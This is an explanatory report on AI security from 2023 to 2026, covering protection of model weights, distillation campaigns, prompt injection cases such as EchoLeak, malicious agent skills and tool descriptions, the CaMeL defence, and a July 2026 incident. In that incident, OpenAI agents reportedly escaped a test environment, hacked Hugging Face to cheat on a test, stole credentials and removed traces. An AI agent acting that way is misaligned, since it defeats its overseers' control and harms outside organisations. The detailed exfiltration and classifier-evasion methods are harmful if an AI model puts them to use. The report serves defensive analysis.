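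In a typical design, the developer encrypts the weights and keeps the decryption key on a separate system. When a server starts, its processor computes a hash of the software in the protected area and signs it with a key built into the chip. The separate system sends the decryption key only if the signature is valid and the hash matches that of the approved software. The processor then decrypts the weights inside the protected area. A cloud administrator who copies the disk gets only encrypted weights. If the administrator changes the software to leak the weights, the hash no longer matches and the separate system does not send the key.

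The developer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the approved software, which may have flaws. Attackers can also break the hardware's protection. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which they attached a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD processors. They could then undermine Nvidia's version as well. The attack requires physical access to the server, so a data centre that uses confidential computing still needs guards.

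RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, though in mid-2024 RAND did not consider it ready for production.

### What the laboratories promise

Google DeepMind's commitments are the easiest to compare with these levels because its Frontier Safety Framework refers to them directly. The February 2025 version recommended security of roughly SL2 for models that could greatly help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Google DeepMind presents these as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that one developer's precautions achieve little if others do not take them.

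In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 standard to its model Claude Opus 4. The company said that two people must approve access to the weights, that staff computers can run only approved programs, and that it limits how fast data can leave the systems holding the weights. These controls resemble SL3, but shortly beforehand Anthropic had narrowed ASL-3 to exclude sophisticated insiders, whom SL3 is meant to stop. ASL-3 also did not cover attacks by a state that singled the company out. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy containing these commitments and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

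OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, requires stronger security for models with more dangerous capabilities but does not use RAND's levels. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had moved some of its technology to computers with no internet connection, put fingerprint scanners on some rooms and blocked outgoing connections unless someone had approved them. Requiring such approval is a common way to limit outgoing data.

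Both companies announced further measures in August 2026, after their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI paused any internal work on the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. It also stopped one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses address models that escape their test systems and do little in themselves to protect the weights from theft. However, some of the same controls serve both purposes. For example, cutting a training machine off from the internet makes it harder for an agent to escape and for a thief to copy files.

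### What outsiders have checked

Outsiders have verified much less than the companies have promised. Auditors certify that large AI companies meet general standards for managing information security, such as ISO 27001. These certificates do not show how long a company could protect its model weights from an attack by a foreign intelligence service. No published audit appears to show which RAND level any of the three companies has reached. In its 2026 report on research secrets, RAND could say only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" measures similar to those at the lower levels.

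A company has good reason to keep the details of a security test private, since they would help attackers. But it could publish the auditor's name, the class of attacker the auditor imitated and whether the attempt succeeded.

Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, was too dangerous for general release, and gave it to selected organisations for defensive work. Tech Brew (2026) puts the number at more than 40. Members of a private Discord group told Bloomberg that they had got access on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the programme. They reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) adds that they went on using the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity.

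The report seems sound, because Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems. Anthropic said it had found no sign that the activity went beyond the supplier. Nobody claimed that the group had copied the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access, which Meta could not do with LLaMA. But SL3 is supposed to prevent this weakness, because it requires suppliers to be about as secure as the company they supply.

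### Copying a model through millions of questions

A competitor can also obtain some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, notes that companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but that most leading providers forbid customers to do so. Distillation produces an imitation. It does not recover the original weights, which Tramèr and colleagues managed to do with much simpler models. The copier still needs a capable model to start from and the chips to train it.

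Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, harmless rewordings of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, coding, computer vision |
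| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' questions with those of unrelated customers. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which gives a new model worked examples to learn from. During its campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

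The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the companies gained. DeepSeek had earlier used about 800,000 examples from its R1 model to teach smaller models to reason. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of that number, while Moonshot's total is about four times the 800,000. Either set of exchanges could be useful if the questions were well chosen, but neither could replace the trillions of tokens used in a model's original training.

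Limiting how many questions each account can ask, as RAND recommends at SL3, offers little protection against somebody with thousands of accounts. Anthropic's figures work out at

16,000,000 / 24,000 ≈ 670

exchanges per account, which an ordinary programmer could easily exceed. The company therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and near-identical prompts. It has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, and shares technical details of the campaigns with other developers. It is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training, without making them worse for customers. This will be difficult, because a clear explanation helps a customer and a rival model for the same reason.

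### How the accused responded

CNN asked the three companies for comment in February. None had replied publicly when TechInformed published its account. OpenAI had made similar accusations against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a US congressional committee, and DeepSeek had not answered those either.

In July the Trump administration accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build its leading model, Kimi K3. China rejected the charge and said its AI industry had progressed independently, according to *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several researchers also objected, citing a lack of evidence, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

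The claim that people at Moonshot collected Claude's answers in bulk is separate from the claim that those answers explain how good Kimi K3 is. On the first, Anthropic says it matched data from the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. That is fairly specific, but Anthropic's post includes no records that an outsider could check. The second claim is much harder to show, because a company can copy a rival's answers and also do original research. Anthropic supports limits on chip exports to China and argues that Chinese progress depends partly on American models, so it has an interest in the second claim.

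It is also unclear how far such copying counts as theft. Fortune (2026) asked where copying ends and standard industry practice begins. AI developers have trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission, so it is awkward for them to object when others train on their models' output.

### How much secrecy is worth its cost

People who want much stricter security base their case mainly on what states could do. RAND cites a statement by the director of the FBI implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. Many of the national security specialists RAND interviewed said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If so, the lack of a known state theft of weights is only weak evidence that none has happened. The highest level of protection may also take years to build, so a company that waits until it has a model worth a major state's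 effort will have to protect it with whatever security it already has. Aschenbrenner made a similar case in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* and urged laboratories to start preparing at once.

Critics reply that strict security slows research. RAND accepts that SL4 reduces productivity and convenience far more than the levels below it, and its experts disagreed most about the measures that would change how people work together. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. If the second group is right, a company could pay for SL5 and still have its weights stolen. RAND's later report on research secrets also finds that its higher security levels restrict ordinary research. Keeping ideas secret is especially harmful to research because researchers make progress partly by talking to each other.

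Secrecy also makes outside scrutiny harder. Graf and colleagues could measure how planted comments get through data filters because the filters for Dolma 3 are public. Nobody outside a company can do the same for a commercial model whose data and methods are secret. But a company can protect its weights without hiding everything else. OpenAI's silence about the 2023 break-in did nothing to protect its models, and it deprived other developers of a warning for more than a year. A company can also let outside researchers study a model without being able to copy it, through the kind of restricted program its own staff use.

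The dispute over open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to download, is harder to resolve this way. A hospital can run such a model on its own machines without sending patients' records to a provider. Researchers can examine its weights for backdoors, and no company can withdraw it from the people who depend on it. However, the developer also cannot recall the model if somebody later finds a dangerous use for it. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that the government monitor the risks of open-weight models but not restrict them yet. RAND takes no general position on publishing. It says the decision should depend on whether a model's risks justify controlling access, and that guarding particular copies is pointless once the model is public.

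The known incidents strongly support SL3. An employee took Google's secrets, a customer's employee leaked Mistral's model, and a contractor's credentials gave access to Mythos. Central storage, fewer people with access and better checks on suppliers address these problems at a cost a large company can bear. The case for SL4 and SL5 depends more on reports that outsiders cannot check and on how dangerous future models turn out to be. It is strongest for models that could help an attacker do serious damage, and weak for models hardly better than those anyone can already download.

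Companies will probably spend too little on security even where the case for it is strong, because they weigh its cost against only their own likely loss. If a thief uses a stolen model to attack hospitals, most of the damage falls on people who had no say in how well the company protected it.

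## Assistants and agents that act on untrusted text, 2023 to 2026

If a language model can open a company's files, an attacker may be able to obtain those files by putting instructions where the model will read them, without needing the model's weights. This kind of prompt injection became a practical problem in 2023, when companies began connecting language models to search engines, mailboxes and documents.

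### Instructions in retrieved text

At first, most people who tried prompt injection were users typing tricks into their own chatbots, which seldom harmed anyone else. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) studied attacks in which the instructions come from a third party, which they called indirect prompt injection. Many assistants answer a question by first retrieving material, such as web pages or e-mails, and adding it to the model's input. Anyone who can write some of that material can get instructions to the model without having access to the model itself.

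The researchers tested the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, and on applications they had built with GPT-4. Bing Chat could read whatever page a user had open in the Edge browser, and invisible text on that page could change its behaviour. The attacker often had to state only a goal, and the model filled in the details, for instance by running further searches for evidence that supported a false claim.

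This kind of attack takes far less skill than computing gradients, since anyone can write an e-mail. Greshake and colleagues predicted that attackers would send instructions to assistants that read mail, look up personal data and write replies, and that the instructions could spread like a worm if each assistant forwarded them. They also noticed that some products filtered what users typed but not what the product retrieved. This is fairly good evidence that the designers trusted retrieved text, since they had considered hostile text but checked for it only in what users typed.

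### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not work

Web developers had dealt with a similar problem in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Suppose the broadband company's website looks up accounts by surname, and a careless programmer has it insert whatever the visitor types directly into an SQL query. A visitor can then type a fragment of SQL instead of a name, and the database will run it.

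This flaw, called SQL injection, can be reliably prevented with a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the surname separately. The database treats whatever goes into the gap as a value to search for, so if a visitor types SQL, the database looks for a customer with that text as a surname.

A language model's input has no such gap. The developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved material form one sequence of tokens, x₁ to xₙ, from which the model computes

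P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ)

the probability of each possible next token given all the earlier ones. Any of those tokens can affect the result, whoever wrote them. Developers can put markers around retrieved text and train the model to ignore instructions inside them. This makes some outputs less likely but rules none of them out.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the application. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent such attacks. The NCSC had become more pessimistic. Two years earlier, according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the agency had said prompt injection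 might turn out to be the "SQL injection of the future".

David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges manages to exploit. Programmers can usually repair such a program, but he argues that they can only make a language model's confusion rarer and less harmful. He also points out that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases that few of them had protected, and that better defaults followed a decade of break-ins. He fears the same will happen with language models.

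### EchoLeak, from the e-mail to the leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their e-mail, files and Teams chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could make Copilot leak this material by sending an employee one e-mail. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the attack worked.

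Microsoft had a classifier meant to stop prompt injections before they reached the model. The researchers worded their e-mail as though the instructions were for the employee and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let it through. The e-mail had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot searched for relevant material. Because the e-mail appeared to cover many workplace subjects, the search was likely to return it. The model's input then contained both an outsider's instructions and the company's confidential documents.

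The instructions got the model to find sensitive information and put it into a web address in its answer. Opening that address would send the information to the attacker's server. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed some ways of writing them. The researchers formatted the address as an image, which a browser loads automatically, so the employee didn't have to click.

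Another safeguard let Copilot's page load images only from approved sites, but these included a Teams service that would fetch content from any address passed to it. The browser therefore contacted Microsoft's service, which contacted the attacker at an address containing the stolen data. The e-mail also told its recipient not to refer to it, so Copilot didn't list it as a source.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. The company knew of no attack on its customers. INCIBE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10. That is Microsoft's own score, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

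Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a product in use, and describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. This seems too strong, since Simon Willison (2025) wrote in a blog post that he had already seen this kind of leak in a dozen products. Ravia's narrower claim is easier to defend. He says that in earlier cases the user had to point the chatbot at a malicious page, or the attacker could take only certain data. He also says that no setting available to a company's administrators would have prevented the attack, though his employer sells protection against such attacks.

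A similar demonstration, ShadowLeak, used ChatGPT's Deep Research feature while it was connected to a Gmail account. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the stolen data was sent from ChatGPT's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers might have seen nothing unusual.

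### Connecting a model to other people's tools

Copilot's answer was enough to leak data, and an agent with tools can do more. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Linking 10 applications to 50 tools could take 500 separate connectors, but a shared standard reduces that to 60, one for each application and each tool.

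The tool's provider supplies a program called an MCP server, which sends the application a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it requires. The application adds this list to the model's input. When the model produces a request for a tool, the application passes the request to the server and adds the reply to the model's input as well.

Outsiders can therefore reach the model through both a tool's description and its replies. A malicious provider can hide instructions in the description, which most users never read. An honest provider's tool can also return hostile text that someone else wrote. In May 2025 Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs demonstrated this with GitHub's own MCP server, which worked as intended throughout. They posted instructions as a problem report in a public project. When the user asked an agent to look through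 the reports, the agent copied information from the user's private projects into the public one.

An MCP server also carries the same risks as any other software package. In September 2025 postmark-mcp, which let assistants send e-mail, began secretly copying every message to an outside address. Earlier versions had been harmless. The attacker needed no prompt injection, because users were already sending their mail through the package.

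### The Amazon Q extension

Version 1.84.0 of the Amazon Q extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code, which Amazon released in July 2025, contained a malicious prompt. An attacker had used an access token with too many permissions to add it to the extension's public code. Amazon Q is an AI assistant for programmers, and the extension had been installed nearly a million times.

The payload included English instructions for an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon replaced the version and said that a syntax error had stopped the code from running and that no customer's resources were affected. The person who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that they wanted to expose Amazon's poor security.

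Scanners for malicious software look for suspicious code, so they can miss a paragraph about deleting a computer's files, which can look like documentation. The paragraph is harmless in a text editor but becomes dangerous once a program on the same machine can read it and has permission to delete files.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

In early 2026 many people installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent that performs tasks using its user's computer and online accounts. Users extend it with skills, packages of written instructions, often with code, from a public registry called ClawHub. Unit 42 points out that a skill gets all of the agent's authority, including access to its files, command line and logged-in accounts.

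Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reported the first large count of malicious skills, after the security company examined every skill on the registry. SC Media adds that 335 of the 341 seemed to come from one campaign. Their instructions told users to first install a "prerequisite", which was a program that recorded what the user typed on Windows and a script that fetched further code on a Mac. *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese security company Antiy, describes the attackers registering as developers and uploading such skills in bulk.

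Two other teams reported much lower figures. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a study for the security company Snyk. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, judged 49 skills "likely malicious".

| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first count | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
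| Koi, updated 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9% |

The teams worked from different copies of a fast-changing registry and used different definitions, so the shares are not directly comparable. One group can also change a share greatly. Koi's first count gave 11.9%, but without the 335 skills that one group uploaded in the main campaign, it would have been 6 skills, or 0.2%. The table does not show how many people installed a malicious skill.

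Some higher figures are hard to trace. Unit 42 attributes an estimate of about 17% for the skills it analysed to the security company Bitdefender. The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) attributes a count of about 900 malicious skills, or 20%, to Snyk, but Snyk's researchers confirmed only 76. They also found at least one "critical" issue in 534 skills (13.4%), but that number comes from automatic scans and includes skills that nobody had confirmed as malicious.

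All 76 confirmed skills contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues explain that the injected text can get the agent to accept code that a person would have refused. Some attacks need no code, so an attacker no longer has to know how to program.

Reviewing a skill before publication doesn't always help, because some skills rely on outside material that can change what they do. This was true of about 2.9% of the skills on ClawHub and 21% of the confirmed malicious ones. One skill, for a website called Moltbook, had the agent download the skill's instructions again each time it ran. The Snyk team didn't accuse the skill's operator of an attack, but whoever controls the server hosting those instructions can change what every user's agent does. Pinning the skill to one version would not prevent this, because the pinned version would still fetch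 new instructions.

A curated list may be safer, since the scans found no critical issues in the 100 most-used skills on another registry, skills.sh. However, the team compared these popular skills with all of ClawHub, and it had seen malicious skills with high download counts.

Agents have made the supply chain longer, because anyone whose writing an agent reads is in effect a supplier. An installation guide or a problem report once had no effect until a person acted on it, and that person might have noticed something odd. An agent can act on the same text within seconds, using its owner's permissions. A company cannot list all these suppliers in an AI bill of materials or ask them to sign their e-mails in advance.

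### Filters and training

The classifier that EchoLeak evaded was a filter, the most common kind of defence. A filter makes an attack harder because the attacker has to get past it and also influence the model behind it. But Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that neither filters nor training can guarantee that an attack will fail. David C is especially wary of blocking known phrases, since an attacker can always reword them. He thinks it is worth marking outside text as data. He also supports logging the model's inputs and tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones may show up in the logs.

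Training appears to have made models more resistant to attack. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran a fixed set of attacks on agents doing office, banking and travel tasks. The attacks worked 36.1% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, never with its newer GPT-5.5, and 1.5% of the time with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But recent tests show that attackers who adapt to a defence usually find a way past it, even with the most advanced models.

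A low success rate is also less reassuring when an attacker can easily try many times. If each e-mail has an independent 1.5% chance of working, an attacker who sends 100 different ones has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

A company can instead assume that an attacker will sometimes control the model's output, and restrict what that output can do. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger harmful actions. David C relays a simple version of least privilege from an online discussion, in which a model processing somebody's text should have only that person's privileges. The limit on the broadband chatbot's access to customer records follows this rule.

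Another approach is to separate private data from outside communication. Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and the ability to send information out the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. The broadband company could have one agent that reads outside e-mail but cannot see customer records, and another that uses the records but cannot contact anyone outside. However, it is hard to find every route by which data can leave. Copilot couldn't send e-mail by itself, but the data still got out through a picture. Separation also rules out some of the most useful products, such as an assistant that answers strangers' e-mails from the company's private files.

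Asking a person to approve each risky action is less safe than it seems. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve things they shouldn't. Designers also have to recognise which actions are risky, and they would probably not have asked an employee to approve the display of an answer in Copilot. Approval probably works best for a few actions that are hard to undo, such as a large refund, where the person can see the amount and the recipient.

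The strictest designs give up flexibility to keep untrusted text away from decisions. A customer-service chatbot can limit the model to choosing from a fixed list of actions, such as linking to the last order or to the password settings, without reading the results. This makes the chatbot very hard to misuse, but it can't discuss a bill. For a task such as collecting invoices, a separate model can read each file and return only "yes" or "no". A malicious file can then be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't make the agent send other files to a stranger.

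### CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, tries to keep more of an agent's flexibility. It uses two models. One sees the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a short program for the task. Suppose an employee of the broadband company asks the agent to send a customer, Ms Lee, a summary of her recent fault reports. The program might be:

```
reports = get_fault_reports("Lee")
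summary = reader("Summarise these reports", reports)
send_email(address_on_file("Lee"), summary)
```

The `reader`, the second model, handles the untrusted reports but has no tools. If a report contains an instruction to e-mail the customer database to a stranger, the database is not sent, because no line of the program does that. The attacker can still distort the summary.

The software that runs the program also records where each value came from and checks it against the company's rules before using a tool. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes an attacker who changes a recipient's address in a document. A rule can stop private data from going to an address that came from an untrusted source.

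Like a parameterised query, CaMeL fixes the command before any untrusted data arrives. The boundary is in ordinary software around the two models, so it doesn't depend on either model to recognise an attack. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed it after what he called two and a half years of alarmingly little progress.

CaMeL blocks nearly all the attacks in standard tests, but measurements differ on how many ordinary tasks an agent can still complete with it. Its designers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a common test of agents, compared with 84% for an agent without it. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, reported that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded in the same test, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%), while SecureClaw completed 59. This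 result may understate CaMeL's performance, because a team promoting its own system has little incentive to make a rival system perform well.

Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom had helped to design CaMeL, found a loss in performance between these two. On a test of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The planning model has to write code for tool replies it hasn't seen, which stronger models do better. The team also had to tell it the format of each tool's replies in advance. Such set-up details may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Other failures come from the design itself, because an agent that must plan before reading can't easily handle a request such as "do whatever this message asks".

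The same team found a gap when several agents work together. In their example, a coordinating agent asked a second agent for a list of job applicants and a third to send a summary to a colleague. All three ran CaMeL. The coordinator kept the list from its planning model but pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. An instruction hidden in the applicants' data then got the third agent to e-mail the data to an outsider.

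To fix this, the team sent the request and the data separately, as a parameterised query does. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. With the fix, no attack succeeded, but the share of maintenance tasks completed fell by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

The tests of CaMeL used no rules about where data may go, so the results show only that attackers could not add new actions. A company would still have to write those rules. CaMeL checks them when the agent uses a tool, but in EchoLeak the data left when the browser displayed an answer, so the company would also have to apply the rules to displayed answers.

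## July 2026: the intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a hub that supplies much of the AI ecosystem with models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the agents were OpenAI's and had left a test environment in which the company was measuring their hacking ability. Hugging Face believes the agents worked out that the hub might host the test's answers and broke in to cheat.

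Most of what outsiders know about the break-in comes from two Hugging Face documents: a short notice, *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), and a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (27 July 2026).

### From Thursday to Monday

The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, such as running a command or sending a request. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian IT company noze, gives the number for each day.

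| Day | Recorded actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment and setting up a base elsewhere |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's machines |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, removing traces |

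The first recorded action came at 02:28 UTC on the Thursday and the last at 14:14 on the Monday, after the security team had cut off the agents' network access. The agents spent about two and a half days of that period inside Hugging Face's systems. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face and kept exploring*, they worked from a coding environment that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. Hugging Face later retrieved some of the agents' logs from that environment.

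The total counts the agents' recorded actions, not attacks on Hugging Face. Nearly 5,000 of these actions took place on the Thursday and Friday, when the agents were mostly still preparing, and most of the total led nowhere. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s rogue AI hack was just the beginning, Hugging Face warns* nevertheless reports that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder, spoke of around 17,000 attacks in a very short time.

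### How a dataset came to run code

When somebody uploads a dataset, a program called a worker opens it and prepares it for visitors to preview and search in a browser. The worker therefore routinely opens files from strangers. A configuration file in the dataset specifies where the data is and how to read it. The agents used malicious configurations to exploit two flaws in this process.

One flaw let the agents read files on the worker's machine. HDF5, a format for large arrays of numbers, allows a file to point to another file that holds the data. Hugging Face checked web addresses in a configuration against a list of permitted sites, but the agents gave a location on the worker's disk, which the check did not cover. The worker read the files there and returned their contents. The agents got the worker's source code and its environment variables, which included passwords and access tokens,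 without running any code of their own.

The other flaw let them run code. The worker used templates, which are text with gaps that software fills by evaluating the expressions written there. This is convenient when a company's own programmers write the templates, but here an outsider could write one whose expressions called ordinary Python functions. As with SQL injection, a reliable remedy is never to evaluate text that an outsider supplies.

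Malicious model files had shown the same risk years earlier, and researchers had already found datasets with malicious scripts on Hugging Face. In 2025 the company's library for loading datasets stopped supporting dataset scripts. That closed the obvious route, but a configuration file can also cause code to run if the software reading it is flexible enough. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* that dataset processing gets almost no security scrutiny because teams treat it as plumbing. This is one specialist's opinion, but it fits the evidence that people building AI systems tended to trust data.

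A hub cannot foresee every flaw of this kind, so it is safer to assume that a worker will sometimes run hostile code. Each job can have its own temporary machine, with permission to read one dataset and write one result, no other secrets, and no route to the rest of the company's network. An attacker who takes over such a worker gains very little. But starting a new machine for every job takes time and money, and datasets that refer to files on other sites stop working.

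### From one worker to several clusters

The worker ran in a cluster, a group of machines that Kubernetes software manages together. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* points out that the agents rarely needed another software flaw after getting in. They mostly used valid credentials and overly broad permissions.

A cloud machine can get credentials proving its identity from an internal address called the metadata service. The worker could reach this address, so the agents were able to impersonate the machine it ran on. They then asked the cluster's management software for other services' credentials and received some valid for 24 hours. One set belonged to a storage program with permission to start programs anywhere in the cluster. At 19:53 UTC on 11 July the agents used it to start a program that gave them full control of a machine, and from there they spread to eleven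 machines.

They also read the cluster's store of secrets, where one entry held 136 keys. At 22:43 they used one stolen credential to become administrators of several clusters. The credential belonged to a connector, a service shared between clusters, which somebody had mistakenly placed in the group with unlimited rights. Hugging Face found that the agents gained full control of two clusters within one second of each other.

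The agents became administrators just over 68 hours after their first recorded action, and less than three hours after taking full control of a machine. If their two and a half days inside ended with the last recorded action, they got in early on the Saturday, roughly 20 hours earlier.

The secrets included a private key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. A stolen token expires, but someone with the signing key can keep making new ones, and the service that normally issues tokens has no record of them. Another stolen key let the agents join an internal network and reach 181 devices. They could also write to a few of the company's internal code repositories, and they proposed a change there to test the release pipeline. A rule that checked changes before running them, one of the few controls that worked, prevented malicious edits to the build scripts.

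### An alert that reached nobody

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and this system connected the signals that revealed the break-in. The notice of 16 July presented this as a success for AI-assisted detection. The busiest day of the attack was a Saturday, and the timeline added that the system had not raised the alert's severity as it should have, so it never called out the staff on duty.

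The agents' traffic was also hard to recognise because they passed commands and stolen data through ordinary public services, including text-sharing sites, more than a hundred temporary web addresses and public datasets on Hugging Face itself. A filter that blocks disreputable sites would have let this traffic through.

The agents split up, scrambled and compressed much of what they sent. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered once they had worked out the key. A company that stopped there might have left the other three-quarters unchanged. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the logs also contained the agents' commentary on their own work and test code that looked like real malware.

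### Why hosted models refused to help

To make sense of all this, Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, which run on their providers' servers. This meant sending them large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and the providers' safety systems blocked the requests. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable. A provider sees the text of a request but not the circumstances behind it, and an investigator asking what a piece of malware does and how to decode it may use the same words as a criminal who wants to reuse it.

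Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, so no outside provider could block the work. The attack data and the credentials it contained stayed inside the company. The analysis took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally have expected.

OpenAI and Anthropic give approved security specialists access to more capable models with fewer restrictions. Such approval could solve the problem for a company that already has it, but SANS warns that applying for an exception is no substitute for having a model the company has already tested. A small firm that cannot afford the hardware to run a model as large as GLM-5.2 could arrange approved access in advance.

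The intrusion soon became part of the dispute over open-weight models. Hugging Face's own monitoring had found the break-in, and the commercial models' refusals demonstrably obstructed only the analysis, which people could have done more slowly. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that effective defence would have been impossible without moving away from restricted commercial models. Nvidia cited the case when it launched an alliance in support of open models. It had a commercial interest in the argument, since it sells the chips that many people run such models on and agreed in September to buy Hugging Face. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that open models may sometimes help attackers more than defenders and that developers should test for this before release.

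The incident does little to settle that question. It shows that an open-weight model can be very useful to a defender, but it provides no evidence of how much such models help attackers. These attackers were running on OpenAI's models, with safeguards the company had deliberately reduced.

### What the agents touched

Hugging Face reported that the agents accessed customer content in only five datasets, all connected with ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of hacking ability. The agents also read records of search queries and an internal database belonging to the dataset service. They did not write to the database, and network records rule out bulk copying from it.

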